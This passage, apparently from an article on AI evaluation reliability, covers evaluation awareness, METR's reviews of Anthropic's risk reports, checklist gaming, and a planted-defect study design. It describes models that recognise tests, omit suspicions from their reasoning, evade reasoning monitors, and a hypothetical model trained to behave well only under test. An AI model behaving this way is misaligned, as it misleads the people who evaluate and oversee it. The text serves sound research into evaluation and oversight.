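With h = 50% and a = 80%, the measured rate is 10%. If a new version's measured rate is 2.5%, training may have made a large improvement by cutting h to 12.5% while a stayed at 80%. Or h may still be 50% while a has risen to 95%, in which case the new version is as dangerous in use as the old one. Both explanations predict the same score, so the team can't distinguish them by repeating the test.

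Researchers can try to separate the two by looking only at runs where the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test. This works if the model always writes down its suspicions. If the new version left half of them out, its rate of misbehaviour in those runs would be about 5% instead of the true 50%.

Models can also say that they are in a test when they are not. Mythos 5 sometimes concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. A count of these statements can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often models recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has concluded that the situation isn't real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves much less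 weight.

The problem seems to be growing. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A test can therefore lose its value even if its developers change nothing. McGregor and colleagues define a reliable benchmark as one that can inform decisions in a stated setting for a specified period. The rebuilt refusal benchmark might have been reliable for 2024 models but not for 2026 models, and its BetterBench score would be the same in both years.

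More realistic tests and comparisons with records of ordinary use should help. Developers hold most of those records, so outside reviewers need their cooperation.

### Results that nobody published

Reviewers who work from public material can judge only what a developer chose to release. Suppose the refusal team tested a model under six setups and reported only the best result. The paper would match the published code, the script would reproduce the result, and the margin of error would be correct for that setup. A reviewer might wonder whether the team had tried other setups but could not tell how many.

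In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed the internal version of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

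No checklist applied to the public version could have produced that finding. The internal report was still Anthropic's own account, and Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions during the publication process.

Wider access can lead to a different kind of disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, drew on extensive unpublished data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether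 Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

Expert reviewers can also find that a conclusion is poorly supported, even if it may be true. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, judged that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A checklist can record that an argument exists, but deciding whether this one was good enough took reviewers who knew the subject and had seen more information than the public had.

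### Can a team game the checklist?

The rebuilt benchmark's points reflected real quality. A less scrupulous team could make changes only to gain points, and a high score might then give a poor test more credibility than it had before. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, applies equally to the scores that benchmarks receive. Yu and colleagues cite it in a similar complaint about safety benchmarks.

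Some of BetterBench's points take little work to earn. A team with working code could spend a few days adding a list of required software, a quick-start guide, a description of the files, comments in the code, a licence and a contact address. These are six of the 32 criteria averaged in the usability score. If the team went from 0 to 15 points on each, its usability score would rise by 6 × 15 / 32, or 2.8 points. A benchmark at 7.5 would move to 10.3 and cross the threshold for reasonably good, even though its requests and grading errors hadn't changed.

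Reuel and colleagues reply to this objection by saying that even easy improvements help. They assume that developers fall short because they don't know what good practice is, not because they intend to.

The reply holds for such developers, as long as nobody trusts the benchmark more than the improvement justifies. Small repairs can lead to larger ones. For example, a contact address lets a chemist report that the benchmark is missing requests about nerve agents, and a quick-start guide lets a sceptic rerun the test.

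It fails when the score changes how people use the benchmark. Suppose ten companies used the refusal benchmark to approve chatbots before it got a good score, and fifty do so afterwards. Each of them has better documentation than before, but five times as many decisions now depend on a test that can't detect Model B, so the harm could grow even though the benchmark improved. Discussing other fields, Reuel and colleagues cite work on environmental quality, according to which a misleading benchmark is the worst case and benchmarks should never be the basis of final decisions.

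The reply is even weaker for developers who would benefit from a good result. They will do the easiest things first, and the scoring does little to discourage this, because a team that barely meets a criterion gets the same 10 points as one that almost fully meets it. Direct tests are harder to pass through writing alone. For example, a better-written paper would not have stopped BenchJack, the program that attacks benchmarks automatically.

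### Planting defects to measure detection

Reuel and colleagues tested BetterBench by asking its intended users to comment on it, and McGregor and colleagues tested BenchRisk by comparing five reviewers' answers. Neither test started from benchmarks with known defects, so neither shows how often a checklist would catch a bad evaluation. Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they catch defects, because they may all miss the same ones.

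A better study would take benchmarks that several teams had already examined closely and plant defects in copies of some of them. Researchers might replace a grader with one that misses politely worded harmful replies, delete every request about one hazard, cut the number of attempts the model gets, or remove the unfavourable results from the paper. They would adjust the documentation to match, so that each copy still looked professional.

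Reviewers would then decide whether each benchmark was fit for a stated use, without knowing which ones had been altered. No reviewer would get two versions of the same benchmark. Half the reviewers would use the checklist and half only their own judgement, to show what the checklist adds. The study would need sound benchmarks as well as altered ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every defect.

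Suppose 30 of 100 benchmarks are defective, and reviewers using the checklist catch 60% of the defective ones and pass 80% of the sound ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Sound | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the 68 benchmarks that pass, 12 (18%) are defective. A pass lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to 18%, but a regulator who relied on it would still be wrong about one time in six. Rejection is even less reliable, since 14 of the 32 rejected benchmarks are sound. The figures also depend on how common defects are. If 60 of the 100 benchmarks were defective and the reviewers were just as good at telling defective benchmarks from sound ones, 43% of those that passed would be defective.

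A single detection rate would hide how detection differs between kinds of defect, which is the most useful result. Reviewers might catch most of the missing margins of error but hardly any of the missing results. If a defect leaves no trace in the material, they would pass defective benchmarks as often as sound ones. In the example, 24 of the 30 defective benchmarks would then pass along with the same 56 sound ones, so 30% of the benchmarks that passed would be defective, the same share as before the review.

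Measuring the detection rate precisely would take many reviews. If reviewers caught 18 of 30 planted defects, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. Narrowing that range to roughly 10 points either way would take nearly 100 defects of each kind. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The researchers could include real cases, such as CVE-Bench before and after its repairs, as long as the reviewers didn't already know the history.

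Studying evaluation awareness requires a different version of the study, because there is nothing to alter in the benchmark. Researchers would have to train a model to behave well in the test's format and badly elsewhere, as Model B does, and then check whether evaluators who didn't know about the training noticed anything. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a developer's assessment before release should lower estimates of the risk only if such assessments reliably detect misalignment. This requires that the model cannot evade detection and that training has not hidden the bad behaviour without removing it.

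Anthropic cites its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely in its models. AGENT4SCI's developers tried their cheating detector on runs they knew contained cheating. Both check models or their work, but a planted-defect study would also have to test the people who read the evaluation and decide whether to believe it.
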